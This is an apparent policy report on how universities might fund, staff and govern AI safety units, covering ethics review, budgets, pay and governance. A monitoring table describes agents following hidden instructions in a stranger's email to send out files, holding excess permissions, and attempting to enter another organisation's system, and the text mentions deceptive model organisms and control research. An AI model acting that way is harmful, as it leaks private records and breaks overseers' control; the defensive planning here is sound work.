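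Under the plan, campuses would assess a tool's risks before buying it and throughout its use. Each campus would have a council, with coordination across the system, and a public database would list the university's AI tools. Nonnecke said the database should include every tool that poses more than a moderate risk to individual rights. A student could then find out, for instance, that a campus uses software to sort applications, without searching through entries for spelling checkers.

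McMillan does not say whether a council can block a purchase, or who decides when a council and a department disagree. This matters because the department that wants a tool usually has its own budget and a deadline. The article also describes plans rather than results. UCLA's inventory of AI tools and its project reviews came later, but it is unclear whether they carry out the system-wide plan. It is also unclear how many campuses have working councils and how complete the public database is.

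### A watch between committee meetings

Committees that meet a few times a term can miss important changes. McIntosh's 2026 opinion article in Times Higher Education, *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, describes four days in June when Anthropic released its Fable model and the US government then suspended foreign nationals' access to it. Anthropic had to take the model offline. McIntosh thinks most universities could not have said on that Friday which courses depended on Fable, what they would use instead or how long the switch would take.

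He does not want committees to deliberate faster, because careful deliberation makes their decisions legitimate. He proposes that a university appoint a person or small team to follow AI developments, find out how staff are using the technology and report to the committee between surveys. The committee would decide in advance which developments it must hear about. It could reject the team's advice but would have to consider it before deciding, much as some committees refuse to take a paper that lacks legal sign-off.

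McIntosh claims that committees lack information, and a 2026 survey he cites supports this. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology, surveyed nearly 2,000 higher education staff in the United States and found that 94 per cent used AI tools for work, 56 per cent used tools their institution had not provided or approved, and 46 per cent knew of no policy on the subject. He offers weaker evidence for a solution. At RMIT University, where he works, a senior leader presented the AI strategy to a network of more than 900 people and took questions, which is useful but falls well short of continuous monitoring.

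In *Head of "We Should Probably Not Do That"*, an essay on Tulane University's technology website, Blaine Fisher (2026) is more concerned with who can act on a warning. Fisher starts with OpenAI's advertisement for a Head of Preparedness, who would lead the company's work on risks from its models, and asks what similar work would involve in everyday settings, including a university.

In the main example, which is hypothetical, a student writes a long, panicked message because an online exam will not open. An AI tool summarises it for the support desk as a non-urgent login problem, a busy employee puts it in the ordinary queue, and the student misses the exam. Fisher would keep the original message on the screen by default and automatically prioritise messages with words such as "exam". The word list would sometimes be wrong, but staff would be less likely to rely on the summary alone.

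Fisher also recalls a launch at another organisation, where a tool had done well on clean test data but gave confident recommendations from incomplete live records. A junior analyst noticed, but the warning got lost among other messages, and the one person with authority to switch the feature off was on a plane. A campus office could avoid this by naming a deputy for every tool and practising shutdowns, rather than relying on what Fisher calls "paper safety", meaning safety documents that nobody opens.

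### What an office would monitor

Agents make this harder because they act as well as answer. If a professor lets an agent use her own login, it may be able to open everything she can, including student records, and the university's logs may attribute its actions to her. An office would therefore want agents to have separate accounts, each with a named owner and only the permissions it needs. It could then watch for problems such as these:

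| What to monitor | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An agent that books meetings can also open exam marks | Remove the extra access |
| Hidden instructions | An agent reads a stranger's email and starts sending files to a new address | Suspend the account and examine the email |
| Changes to models | A developer alters or withdraws the model behind a campus service | Repeat the tests or use the fallback |
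| Performance in use | Staff keep correcting a tool that did well in testing | Return to the manual process until someone finds the fault |
| Activity outside the university | An agent tries to get into another organisation's system | Cut its network access and warn the organisation |

The office could learn about other failures from public incident databases. But it would also need its own records, since minor faults on one campus rarely reach the news.

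Detailed logs could expose students' private questions and researchers' unpublished ideas. It would usually be enough to record which files an agent opened and where it sent them, without storing every conversation. The office would still miss many agents that run on personal laptops and outside accounts, so it would depend on people to report them. Fisher warns that punishing those who raise problems leads people to stay silent. A quick registration form with no penalty for past use would probably uncover more agents than a ban.

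A university with a chief AI officer could give that person the job. The officer would then have to halt tools that their own office had promoted, so someone else should at least be able to order a temporary stop.

### Delay and paperwork

COGR, an association of American research institutions, objected to extra review in its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024). It was responding to a possible change in how the National Science Foundation judges proposals, but its arguments also apply to universities' own reviews. COGR warned that another layer of review might duplicate existing work, and that growing requirements could discourage risky research or drive good scientists to companies, which face fewer rules.

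Stanford's experience suggests that review causes little delay. The panel exchanges comments with researchers over one to two weeks, and Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape but received few. However, nearly all the interviewees who suggested additions also said they lacked time for a more burdensome process. The survey could not include anyone who had avoided the grant because of the review, so it cannot rule out COGR's worry that review discourages people.

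The complaint about duplication has more support. Fourteen of the 35 statements from the smaller projects discussed matters that an IRB should handle, such as participants' consent, and panellists raised them too. One engineer who had to reply twice called the last round "busy work" because the questions would not change the research. Clearer instructions could reduce the overlap, and the organisers have rewritten theirs.

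COGR suggests that only applicants to riskier programmes should write a detailed assessment, while others sign a standard statement that they have considered the risks and found no significant ones. This would save time, as would an initial check by staff, which Bernstein and colleagues estimate could halve the number of proposals that professors read. Without either measure, 400 proposals with two readers each would need at least 800 readings. But a signed statement helps only if researchers recognise their own risks, and the Stanford panel found new risks even in most of the projects it cleared. An initial check by someone outside the team would therefore be safer.

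Researchers can also learn to write what reviewers want. Early statements at Stanford often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the form now requires a plan to reduce it. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) says that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers and proposes a further review after the research. Stanford's organisers planned to ask for yearly updates. The 2026 seed grants require a final report on findings, impact and future plans, but the call does not specifically require researchers to say whether they kept their promises to the panel.

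### Academic freedom and expertise

Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection about academic freedom by pointing out that researchers can seek money elsewhere. This is a good answer for one programme of small grants but, as they acknowledge, it would fail if most funders adopted the same review. It would also fail if a university required its panel's approval for all AI research.

Most of the researchers surveyed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, and none disagreed more than slightly. In the interviews, 11 people agreed to some extent, but five of them wanted the panel to reject a proposal only after sustained discussion. Engineers had more doubts. One feared that funding would depend on a combined score for scientific merit and benefit to society. Another thought that research with worrying implications could be all the more important to pursue.

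That last point is especially relevant to AI safety, because a researcher testing whether agents obey hidden instructions has to write instructions that might fool them, and a nervous panel could mistake the test for an attack. At least one Stanford panellist wanted to veto several projects. Because the panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, the study cannot show whether it would have used a veto well. A university that gives its panel a veto could publish the grounds for refusal and let researchers appeal to people who had no part in the first decision.

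Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge a project. COGR says reviewers would need training, and that neither they nor applicants have the information to assess some threats to national security. It says predicting what an unknown wrongdoer might do with basic research is an "impossible task". The chemical toxicity case shows that researchers can sometimes foresee a specific misuse, although the tool in that case had an obvious dangerous application.

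Stanford's first panel had members from nine departments, including anthropology and medicine, and they were willing to be corrected by the researchers they reviewed. They asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities, then dropped the question when the team explained that living near an ice sheet does not necessarily mean a greater rise in sea level. Other researchers wanted more help from the panel. One in medicine said it listed concerns without helping researchers decide whether the benefits outweighed them.

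The same panel would be less suited to overseeing agents that are already running. Professors can take two weeks to question a research plan, but if an agent is sending out student records, someone must be able to read the logs and suspend its account within minutes. Universities already employ security staff with some of these skills, though many struggle to hire enough of them.

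## Staffing and cost compared

An AI safety unit's published headcount can include professors with other jobs and students, as well as full-time employees. Berkeley's CHAI lists 60 people, but only 16 of them are researchers, fellows or operations staff.

| Unit | Purpose | Host | People | Main funder | Known money | Permanent posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (closed 2024) | Research | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | About 40 staff at its peak; split by role unknown | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million from its largest grant | Recruits had contracts of two or three years |
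| CHAI | Research | University of California, Berkeley | 10 professors, 6 researchers, 7 fellows, 21 graduate students, 13 interns, 3 operations staff | Open Philanthropy | About $2.4 million a year from the 2021 renewal | Professors have departmental posts; other terms mostly unknown |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Tracking | MIT FutureTech | Core team of 8, including 1 software engineer, plus short-term collaborators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
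| New York's centre | Testing and research | Binghamton University | 2 interim co-directors; more than 80 affiliates who keep their existing jobs; own staff unknown | Tom Secunda and other donors | $30 million gift; $25 million in capital funds | Unknown |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Testing and research | Nanyang Technological University | 1 executive director; other staff unknown | National Research Foundation and IMDA | S$50 million over five years, for all of the Digital Trust Centre's work | Unknown |
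| CASMI | Research | Northwestern University | 1 director; other staff unknown | UL Research Institutes | $7 million over three years | Unknown; outside projects ran for up to two years |
| CRAIG | Research | Ohio State and three partners | Faculty with other duties; 30 doctoral researchers planned over five years | Member companies | Up to $550,000 a year in fees; $1.47 million from NSF | Unknown; most projects last one year |
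| Ethics and Society Review | Oversight | Stanford University | Panel of professors with other duties; paid staff unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Panellists have other university posts |

Universities publish the size of a gift more readily than the terms of the jobs it pays for. The New York center's budget is particularly hard to estimate because *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* mentions state operating support in addition to the gift and the capital money, but doesn't give the amount of that support.

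### Which roles each purpose needs

A research unit can start with professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, whom universities already know how to hire. It needs research engineers once its experiments become too large for a student to build and maintain, for instance when a team wants to retrain the same model fifty times with small changes. One engineer may be enough for theoretical work such as the off-switch game. Managers matter even in a unit that does only theory, as FHI's unspent grant shows.

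Tracking requires data coders, at least to check the software's classifications, settle disputed cases and revise the categories. A social scientist can measure how often two coders agree, and a software engineer keeps the database working. A lawyer can advise part-time on questions such as how the European Union's AI Act would classify a system.

A testing unit depends most on research engineers, because faulty test software can hide real dangers or report false ones. Security staff try to break the model's safeguards and also keep the model inside the test environment. The unit needs a lawyer to negotiate with developers over access and what it may publish, and a social scientist for tests that involve people, such as whether a chatbot manipulates its users. Biologists and other specialists can advise for a few days at a time. New York's centre also intends to train AI safety experts (Spangler,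 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*), so it will need people with time to supervise students.

Oversight requires part-time reviewers for research proposals, as at Stanford, and security staff available whenever agents are running. An office also needs a lawyer who understands privacy and purchasing contracts, and a manager to check whether researchers kept the promises they made to get approval.

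### The 2019 roadmap

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) recommended something much larger, a set of national centres that would each receive about $100 million a year for at least ten years. Each centre's budget would support roughly 100 full-time faculty, 50 visiting fellows, 200 AI engineers and 500 students, and their computing. Each centre would serve several universities and concentrate on one broad theme. Trustworthy AI was a suggested theme, but most of the others had little to do with safety.

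The plan had two engineers for every professor, while CHAI lists ten professors and one research engineer. The plan's $100 million was a modest sum for 850 people, at about $118,000 each, including computing. It could cover them all only because more than half were students.

Gil and Selman also proposed laboratories inside working hospitals, schools and other real settings, at about the same annual cost. Among other things, these laboratories would test whether AI systems were safe, secure and reliable before people adopted them widely. Each would have about 50 permanent AI researchers, 50 visitors, 100 to 200 engineers, and 100 subject specialists and other staff. These laboratories are the closer model for a testing unit, with two to four engineers for each permanent researcher.

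No American AI centre with long-term funding was then close to this size. Of the roadmap's examples, the University of Maryland's language centre had the largest research staff. It had about 60 researchers and 70 visitors, and worked mainly on defence. The privately funded Allen Institute for AI had more than 40 senior researchers and 60 support staff.

From 2020 the government funded a series of smaller centres, the National AI Research Institutes, through the National Science Foundation. Each typically received about $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year, which is 4 per cent of the annual budget the roadmap proposed for one centre. The institutes bring several universities together, as the roadmap proposed, but cannot employ hundreds of engineers on that budget. New York's $30 million gift would fund one of the proposed centres for less than four months.

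### Pay

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* gives the best recent figures for academic pay in computing, as of July 2025. Median salaries in computer science departments were:

| Rank | Public universities | Private universities |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | $129,000 | $147,000 |
| Associate professor | $145,000 | $166,000 |
| Full professor | $201,000 | $230,000 |

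The Computing Research Association surveyed salaries at 134 departments, colleges and schools and found that full professors at the most research-intensive universities earned a third more than those in the next tier, while assistant professors earned only 13 per cent more. A safety unit at a less wealthy university might therefore recruit a promising young researcher but struggle to keep them.

University engineers can earn much less than professors. Binghamton University advertised for a *Research Computing Facilitator* to help researchers use powerful computers, at $85,000 or more depending on experience. A research engineer in a safety unit would do a different job, but a personnel office might well start from a similar pay grade.

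*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) contrasted an average of $113,000 for American computer science professors with $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. These figures are now out of date. They were also never quite comparable, because the company figure is total compensation, which usually includes bonuses and shares. There seems to be no equally broad survey of AI companies' pay for 2025 or 2026, but their revenue has since grown very quickly, so the gap may well be wider.

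Ordinary employers pay new graduates much less. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reports on a survey of 150 organisations, which expected to pay new engineering doctorates an average of $117,375 in 2026 and computer science doctorates slightly more. Both figures were falling. A university offering new graduates $130,000 could compete with many of these employers, but probably not with OpenAI or Anthropic, which hire people with the skills a testing unit needs.

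### Where new doctorates go

Most new AI doctoral graduates go into industry, but industry's share is no longer rising. Stanford HAI reports that 62.75 per cent of those in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, while 31.59 per cent stayed in academia and fewer than 5 per cent went into government. Industry's share was nearly 70 per cent in 2020, according to Klyman and colleagues. The pattern is similar in computing as a whole, where the Computing Research Association found that industry hired 61.4 per cent of new doctoral graduates with known jobs in 2025, compared with 60.4 per cent in 2020.

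Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that the number of new AI doctorates rose by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024, that industry's share stayed flat, and that all of the growth went to academia. If "growth" means the number of graduates, these statements can't all be true, because a flat share of a larger total means that industry hired more people too. Academia's share may have grown at the expense of government and other employers. Either way, universities are getting more of these graduates than before, which is more encouraging for a new safety unit than the usual account of a brain drain.

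The supply of new computer science PhDs may shrink. At 63 departments and schools with consistent records, the number of doctorates rose by 50.6 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but new doctoral enrolments fell by 15 per cent in 2025. A doctorate takes about five years, so a unit that hires now can choose from more graduates than one that hires around 2030.

Many of these students come from abroad. The Computing Research Association classed 64 per cent of new computer science doctoral students in 2025 as non-resident. An order like the one that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable model could therefore stop most of the doctoral students on a university team from finishing a test.

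Foreign researchers may also be less willing to stay. AAU, an association of research universities, describes a survey in which young scientists based in America compared their current plans with those they had six months earlier, before a new administration disrupted research. The share likely to stay in academia fell from 66 to 44 per cent, and the share likely to stay in the country fell from 93 to 72 per cent. The survey covered science in general and relied on people's memory of their earlier plans, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers. A secure, well-funded post might attract some of those thinking of leaving.

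### Computing

According to Klyman and colleagues, academics with any access to advanced AI processors typically had between one and eight in 2024. Princeton bought 300 that year, the same week Meta announced it would buy 350,000. The United Nations University, citing the latest AI Index, reports that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025.

Academic researchers in some places now have much better access to computing power. A larger Empire AI computer, Beta, began operating in New York in August 2026. In EIN Presswire's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*, Governor Hochul calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country, though she is promoting her own project. The National Science Foundation has also announced funding for state and regional computing hubs. Researchers elsewhere may still depend on what their departments can afford.

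The gap with companies matters less for testing models than for building them. A university can't train a rival to GPT-6 Astra, but testers need only enough processors to run open-weight models and enough money for access to closed ones. A team studying how a danger develops during training needs far more computing power, because it has to train models itself.

### A budget for ten people

Suppose an American public university sets up a testing unit with ten full-time staff. A plausible annual budget would be:

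| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 at $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Researchers | 2 at $130,000 | $260,000 |
| Research engineers | 4 at $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Security engineer | 1 at $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Social scientist | 1 at $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Manager | 1 at $90,000 | $90,000 |
| **Total salaries** | | **$1,400,000** |
| Benefits | 35 per cent of salaries | $490,000 |
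| Computing | Processors and fees for closed models | $400,000 |
| Other costs | Travel, equipment, part-time lawyers and specialists | $210,000 |
| **Total direct costs** | | **$2,500,000** |
| Indirect costs | 10 per cent of all direct costs | $250,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,750,000** |

The salaries for the director and the two researchers are close to the public medians for full and assistant professors. The other salaries and the rates for benefits, computing and indirect costs are assumptions, which a real university would replace with its own figures. The budget also assumes that everyone works the whole year, prices do not change, and the university already has suitable rooms. It includes no students.

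Ten rented processors running all year at $3 an hour each would cost about $263,000 (10 × 8,760 × $3), leaving $137,000 for closed models. At $2 per agent attempt, that would pay for about 68,500 attempts, or 228 tests of 300 attempts each. This is enough to examine several models a year in some detail, but a few long, expensive tasks could use up the money quickly.

The total depends heavily on the university's rate for indirect costs, and about as much on engineers' pay. A 50 per cent rate would raise the total to $3.75 million. Paying the five engineers $85,000 each, the starting figure in Binghamton's advertisement, would cut the original total to about $2.3 million, but the unit might have trouble filling the posts. Matching the 2024 figure of $335,000 for company researchers would raise the original total to about $4.1 million, and each engineer would then earn far more than the director.

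### What $30 million buys

New York's $30 million gift could support a permanent unit or a larger temporary one. As an endowment with a 4.5 per cent payout, it would provide $1.35 million a year. The centre could instead spend $3 million a year for ten years.

In the ten-person budget, salary and benefits average $189,000 per post. Adding each post's share of the other direct costs brings this to $250,000, and indirect costs bring it to $275,000 at the 10 per cent rate or $375,000 at 50 per cent. The gift would therefore pay for:

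| Costs included | Posts from an endowment | Posts over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits only | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| All direct costs | 5.4 | 12 |
| With 10 per cent for indirect costs | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| With 50 per cent for indirect costs | 3.6 | 8 |

An endowment would pay for about half of the ten-person unit at the lower indirect-cost rate, so the centre would have to raise money every year to employ the rest. Spending the money over ten years would cover the whole unit and leave $250,000 a year.

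An endowment would take a little over 22 years to pay out $30 million, longer than FHI existed. A donor has good reason to spend sooner if the next decade is the most important one for AI safety, but people will probably still need independent tests of AI after the money runs out.

These sums leave out investment returns and pay rises. A ten-year fund that earned 5 per cent a year on its unspent money could pay out about $3.9 million a year instead of $3 million. But if pay and prices rose by 3 per cent a year, $3 million in the tenth year would buy only what $2.3 million buys in the first. To keep up with inflation, an endowment has to earn more than it pays out.

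The actual terms of the gift may differ from both versions. The Office of Governor Hochul called it "seed funding", which suggests that the money is meant to be spent rather than preserved. The office did not say how quickly the donors will pay or whether they reserved part of the gift for particular posts. State operating support could also change the number of staff.

### Ways to close the gaps

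Joint appointments let a unit use a professor's expertise without paying a full salary. At the public median salary for an assistant professor, one day a week would cost about $35,000 a year with benefits. That is good value for a specialist the unit needs occasionally, but paying 80 scientists in New York's network at that rate would cost about $2.8 million a year, nearly all of what a gift spent over ten years would provide annually. Unpaid affiliates cost nothing, but a director can't require them to finish a test by a company's release date.

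A department can also create a relevant post itself. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor* invited applications in AI and society for September 2026, with AI safety as one of several possible areas. Such a professor could work with the new centre but would still have to satisfy the School of Computing to get tenure, and repeating the same test on each new model might produce few papers. Klyman and colleagues suggest that universities change how they give credit and assess people for tenure to reward work in large teams. Without such a change, professors would have less reason to do routine testing than staff with less secure jobs.

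Fellowships are a cheap way to bring in new people, and the 2019 roadmap planned 50 visitors for each centre. Binghamton University also expects postdoctoral fellows and graduate students to take part in the New York centre's research. A two-year fellowship suits someone with their own research project but is less suitable for the core staff of a testing team. If all ten staff had two-year contracts, about five would leave each year, and if each replacement took three months to learn the job, the unit would lose 15 months of work a year, more than one full-time post.

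A separate pay scale for engineers most directly addresses the shortage that a testing unit would face. Raising five engineers from $85,000 to $150,000 would cost $325,000 a year before benefits. They would still earn less than company researchers, but some people would accept that to publish their results or to work for the public. The scale could cause difficulty within the university, because $150,000 is more than the median associate professor earns at a public university, and other departments would want the same scale for their own engineers. A university could limit the scale to posts with on-call duties or scarce security skills. It could also have an outside non-profit employ the engineers, much as one employs Russell's assistant at CHAI, if developers would still give them access to confidential models.

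If Empire AI supplied the ten processors free, the ten-person unit's direct costs would fall by only about a tenth. Salaries and benefits make up three-quarters of those costs. Shared computing would help more with studies that involve training models and with recruitment, since researchers like to work where they can run large experiments. A developer might refuse to let the unit run a confidential, unreleased model on a computer shared with other universities. The unit would then need its own secure machines and someone to maintain them.

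## Arguments for and against a separate unit

In May, Long Island University (2026) announced a centre for AI education, research, workforce training and innovation, which will serve more than 150 academic programmes. A university with such a centre already funds AI innovation and literacy. Whether it should also fund a separate safety unit depends on what the unit would do that existing programmes, companies and non-profits would not.

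### Research that companies neglect

Supporters of separate units argue that AI companies have little reason to do some kinds of safety research, so universities should do that work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines this premise. It covers 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It assigns each paper to the category that fits best, then considers how the research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

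| Research area | Papers | Companies' reasons for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful |
| Interpretability, or how a model reaches its answers | 19 | May lead to better models and attract staff |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows sales for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help to satisfy regulators |
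| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Limits on it could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | Any payoff is distant |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and misuse |
| Model organisms, which are simple models built to misbehave | 1 | Results could alarm the public or create legal liability |
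| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Useful, but responsibility for failures is unclear |
| Control of models that may be untrustworthy | 0 | No clear obstacle if outsiders show that it works |

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception creates a record that it knew of the danger, which could count against it in court. If AI agents from several companies cause harm together, each company can blame the others.

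The paper counts probably understate what the companies were doing. DeepMind had published research on cooperation between agents that the search missed, for instance because of a paper's title or because the first author worked elsewhere. Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms despite the weak incentives. The Hugging Face breach has since given OpenAI an obvious reason to study how agents behave in groups.

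Competition for computing may also hold back safety research at companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that a chip doing safety research neither serves customers nor improves the next model. Its main scenario gives safety 5 per cent of a company's computing, but this figure is an assumption.

Even if companies leave a gap in safety research, a university unit may not fill it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability could suit academics because it does not require the largest models and leads to publishable papers. But interpretability was already the second most common subject of the companies' safety research, so a unit that followed ordinary academic incentives could duplicate their work.

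Safety evaluations need outsiders because companies may design tests their own models will pass. Contractors who depend on those companies for work may be tempted to do the same. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* makes the same point about companies that grade themselves, and adds that companies focused on quarterly earnings cannot sustain the five to ten years of research that safety requires. But universities have trouble with long projects too, since Berkeley's CHAI and Singapore's institute both rely on five-year grants.

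Companies can reply that outsiders know too little. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* (2026), Anthropic said its institute would use information that only the builders of frontier systems have. That should improve the institute's research, but its staff cannot independently check Anthropic because they work for the company.

A better reply is that neglected research needs money and researchers, but not always a separate unit. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million pledge to the Alignment Project, a global fund for alignment research. The fund had £27 million in total when it announced its first 60 grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

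Professors in ordinary departments can also produce unwelcome findings. Vanderbilt Political Review's *Federal priorities on AI shift between calls for innovation and regulation* reports that Vanderbilt University political scientists tested whether language models could replace human focus groups. They found that safety training made the models worse at imitating particular groups of people. A separate unit is more useful when research needs several engineers, or when someone has to repeat a test on every new model.

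### Promoters as checkers

The head of an office that promotes AI has a reason to overlook the technology's faults. Robbins writes in *What should a university AI czar do?* that most universities' AI chiefs have jobs centred on literacy and adoption, or on computing and suppliers. If one of them withdraws a tool that the office recommended, adoption falls and the office has to admit a mistake, so even a conscientious chief might wait too long to withdraw it.

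The University of Arizona's Office of Responsible Artificial Intelligence is responsible for both introducing AI tools and judging them. The office's head, David Ebert, says in Recently Heard's *Holistic, Human-centered Approach To AI* (2026) that the university is accelerating its technical capabilities while deepening its commitment to using them judiciously. The office consulted more than 1,000 employees and students in autumn 2025, and its associate director said the staff did not want to "rush to failure". This suggests that they take the risks seriously, but they would still have to judge tools they had helped to introduce.

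The University of Minnesota's AI Hub could face a similar conflict. Galin Jones, the vice provost for AI, said the university would match AI innovation to the state's economic priorities and also steward AI's ethical use, according to a university statement quoted in FOX 9's *University of Minnesota launches AI Hub to ‘lead innovation’ as tech advances*. If a profitable tool turned out to be unsafe, the hub's leaders would have to choose which of these aims to put first.

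One argument for a combined office is that its staff know the tools best and hear complaints early. A separate inspector might find out about a fault weeks later, particularly if colleagues feared getting into trouble. A university could also give an existing auditor or security officer the power to halt a tool, without creating a new unit. The conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to put someone outside the AI office in charge of stopping tools, but not to open a research centre, because work on future systems such as CHAI's would not resolve the conflict.

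### What literacy programmes leave out

AI literacy programmes mostly teach risks that other people have already found. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown must foster AI literacy* (2025) proposed that Brown University mark certain courses as AI literacy courses and add AI to its orientation for new students, alongside the topics of alcohol and sexual misconduct. New students would learn the university's AI policies and watch introductory videos. This might help them use chatbots more sensibly, but they would not discover new risks, such as a new way to make an agent leak files.

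Some academics want literacy to cover much more. University of Pittsburgh's *Students need critical AI literacy* argues that students must be able to use AI and also criticise how it is changing society. Times Higher Education's *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong* adds privacy, environmental damage and surveillance at work. In University Affairs' *Universities must steer AI in the public interest*, the provost of Toronto Metropolitan University argues that markets make it difficult for companies to sustain ethical deliberation, which is close to the case for a safety unit. But she describes critical literacy and fair access to AI tools at her own university, and calls for Canadian universities to act together.

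A broader course would cover more harms, but a lecturer cannot warn students about a fault that nobody has found. Literacy programmes can still help find faults. Ten safety staff cannot watch 30,000 people use AI, but students and employees who recognise a fault can report it for the staff to reproduce. A university that cut its literacy programme to pay for a testing unit would lose some of this help.

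### Training specialists

A named unit can give students a supervisor, a project and colleagues who work on safety, as CHAI does for its doctoral students. Safety specialists are in demand. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports more promising projects than people to work on them.

Students have also organised some of this training themselves. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their student group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year. They call that year an outlier and advise other groups to identify promising people through a fellowship and invest heavily in them. The group counted these placements itself, and finding someone a job is different from training them in research for five years. But a student group costs far less than a unit,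 and a university could support one before it hires anybody.

A unit offers more to doctoral students, who need supervisors with money and time. Many of them will leave the university after they graduate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies and non-profits do a growing share of safety research, and one expert interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against traditional academia. These departures benefit the field, but a university that judges the unit only by the unit's publications may see them as a loss.

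### Safety as everyone's job

Opponents of a separate unit worry that other researchers will leave safety to it. They would rather make safety part of every AI project and course. In the Butler Eagle, academics from a land-grant university system propose new courses and degrees to train AI workers who take safety as seriously as innovation. *AI engineers and researchers to advance discovery across humanities and the sciences* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) describes a design studio at University College Dublin, where ethics and compliance specialists could question the design of a hospital tool before anyone builds it. That would probably be cheaper than asking for changes afterwards.

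A separate safety unit could plausibly make a university's other AI researchers less careful, but nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. Universities already have a separate office that inspects for laboratory hazards, while chemists remain responsible for their own experiments.

Stanford's ethics panel raised new issues for most of the smaller projects it reviewed, which is some evidence that project teams need outside help. A university could keep researchers from handing over responsibility to the unit by requiring every project leader to sign a safety plan that the unit may criticise but not write.

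### Competition for money

The ten-person testing unit described in the previous section would cost $2.75 million a year, or about $92 per student at a university with 30,000 students. The unit's direct costs alone would cover the salaries and benefits of about 14 assistant professors of computing, who could teach thousands of students.

The better use of the money depends on what the university already has and what other universities are doing. If students in most subjects cannot take an AI course, new teachers would probably do more good than a safety unit. If the university spends tens of millions on AI and nobody tests the tools, it would probably gain more from its first safety engineer than from another person to promote the tools. The tenth university to test a frontier model adds less than the first, but no other university will check who can open this university's student records.

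Donors often specify what their money is for, so universities can't always choose freely. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, began with $500 million from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. In a 2022 editorial, The Harvard Crimson supported the institute and wanted Harvard to fund a separate one for AI ethics. The student editors argued that no other field requires every new initiative to include ethics research. They also saw an advantage in the donors' neglect of ethics, because they doubted that Zuckerberg and Chan were the right people to fund research on it.

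Two editorial chairs of The Harvard Crimson, Guillermo Hava and Eleanor Wikstrom, published a dissent in the paper. They complained that rich donors decide which subjects grow, and that none of the $500 million seemed to be for AI ethics. They expected the research to benefit Zuckerberg's company, Meta, and suggested stricter limits on large gifts with conditions attached.

Both sides wanted more AI ethics research, but the majority's plan depended on Harvard finding separate money for it. Endowing the ten-person unit at a 4.5 per cent payout would take about $61 million, or roughly an eighth of the Kempner gift. Before accepting a large AI gift, a university could ask that part of it pay for safety. The donor might refuse, or might use the safety money to influence research that ought to be independent, as the majority feared.

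### Independent non-profits

A donor who wants safety research can fund it outside universities. Resolution, a non-profit that works on making advanced AI follow human intentions, was a month old when it announced a $160 million grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calls it its largest AI safety grant. It is about nine times the total of the funder's three grants to CHAI.

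Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution promises pay well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, but not shares like those leading AI companies give their staff. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Most of its founders come from the British government's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research non-profit. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured university post to work on alignment.

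The ten-person university unit costs $275,000 per post each year. At that rate, 80 posts would cost $22 million a year, and the guaranteed $108 million would last almost five years. Resolution's higher pay and computing costs would shorten that period, but few universities could raise enough to run a safety unit of that size.

The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. This speed is mostly due to changes at the funder, which has simplified its approvals and expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026. It could approve a university's grant just as quickly. FHI's delays came after funders had agreed to pay, while Oxford processed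 the money and appointed people, so how quickly Resolution hires will be better evidence of what a non-profit gains.

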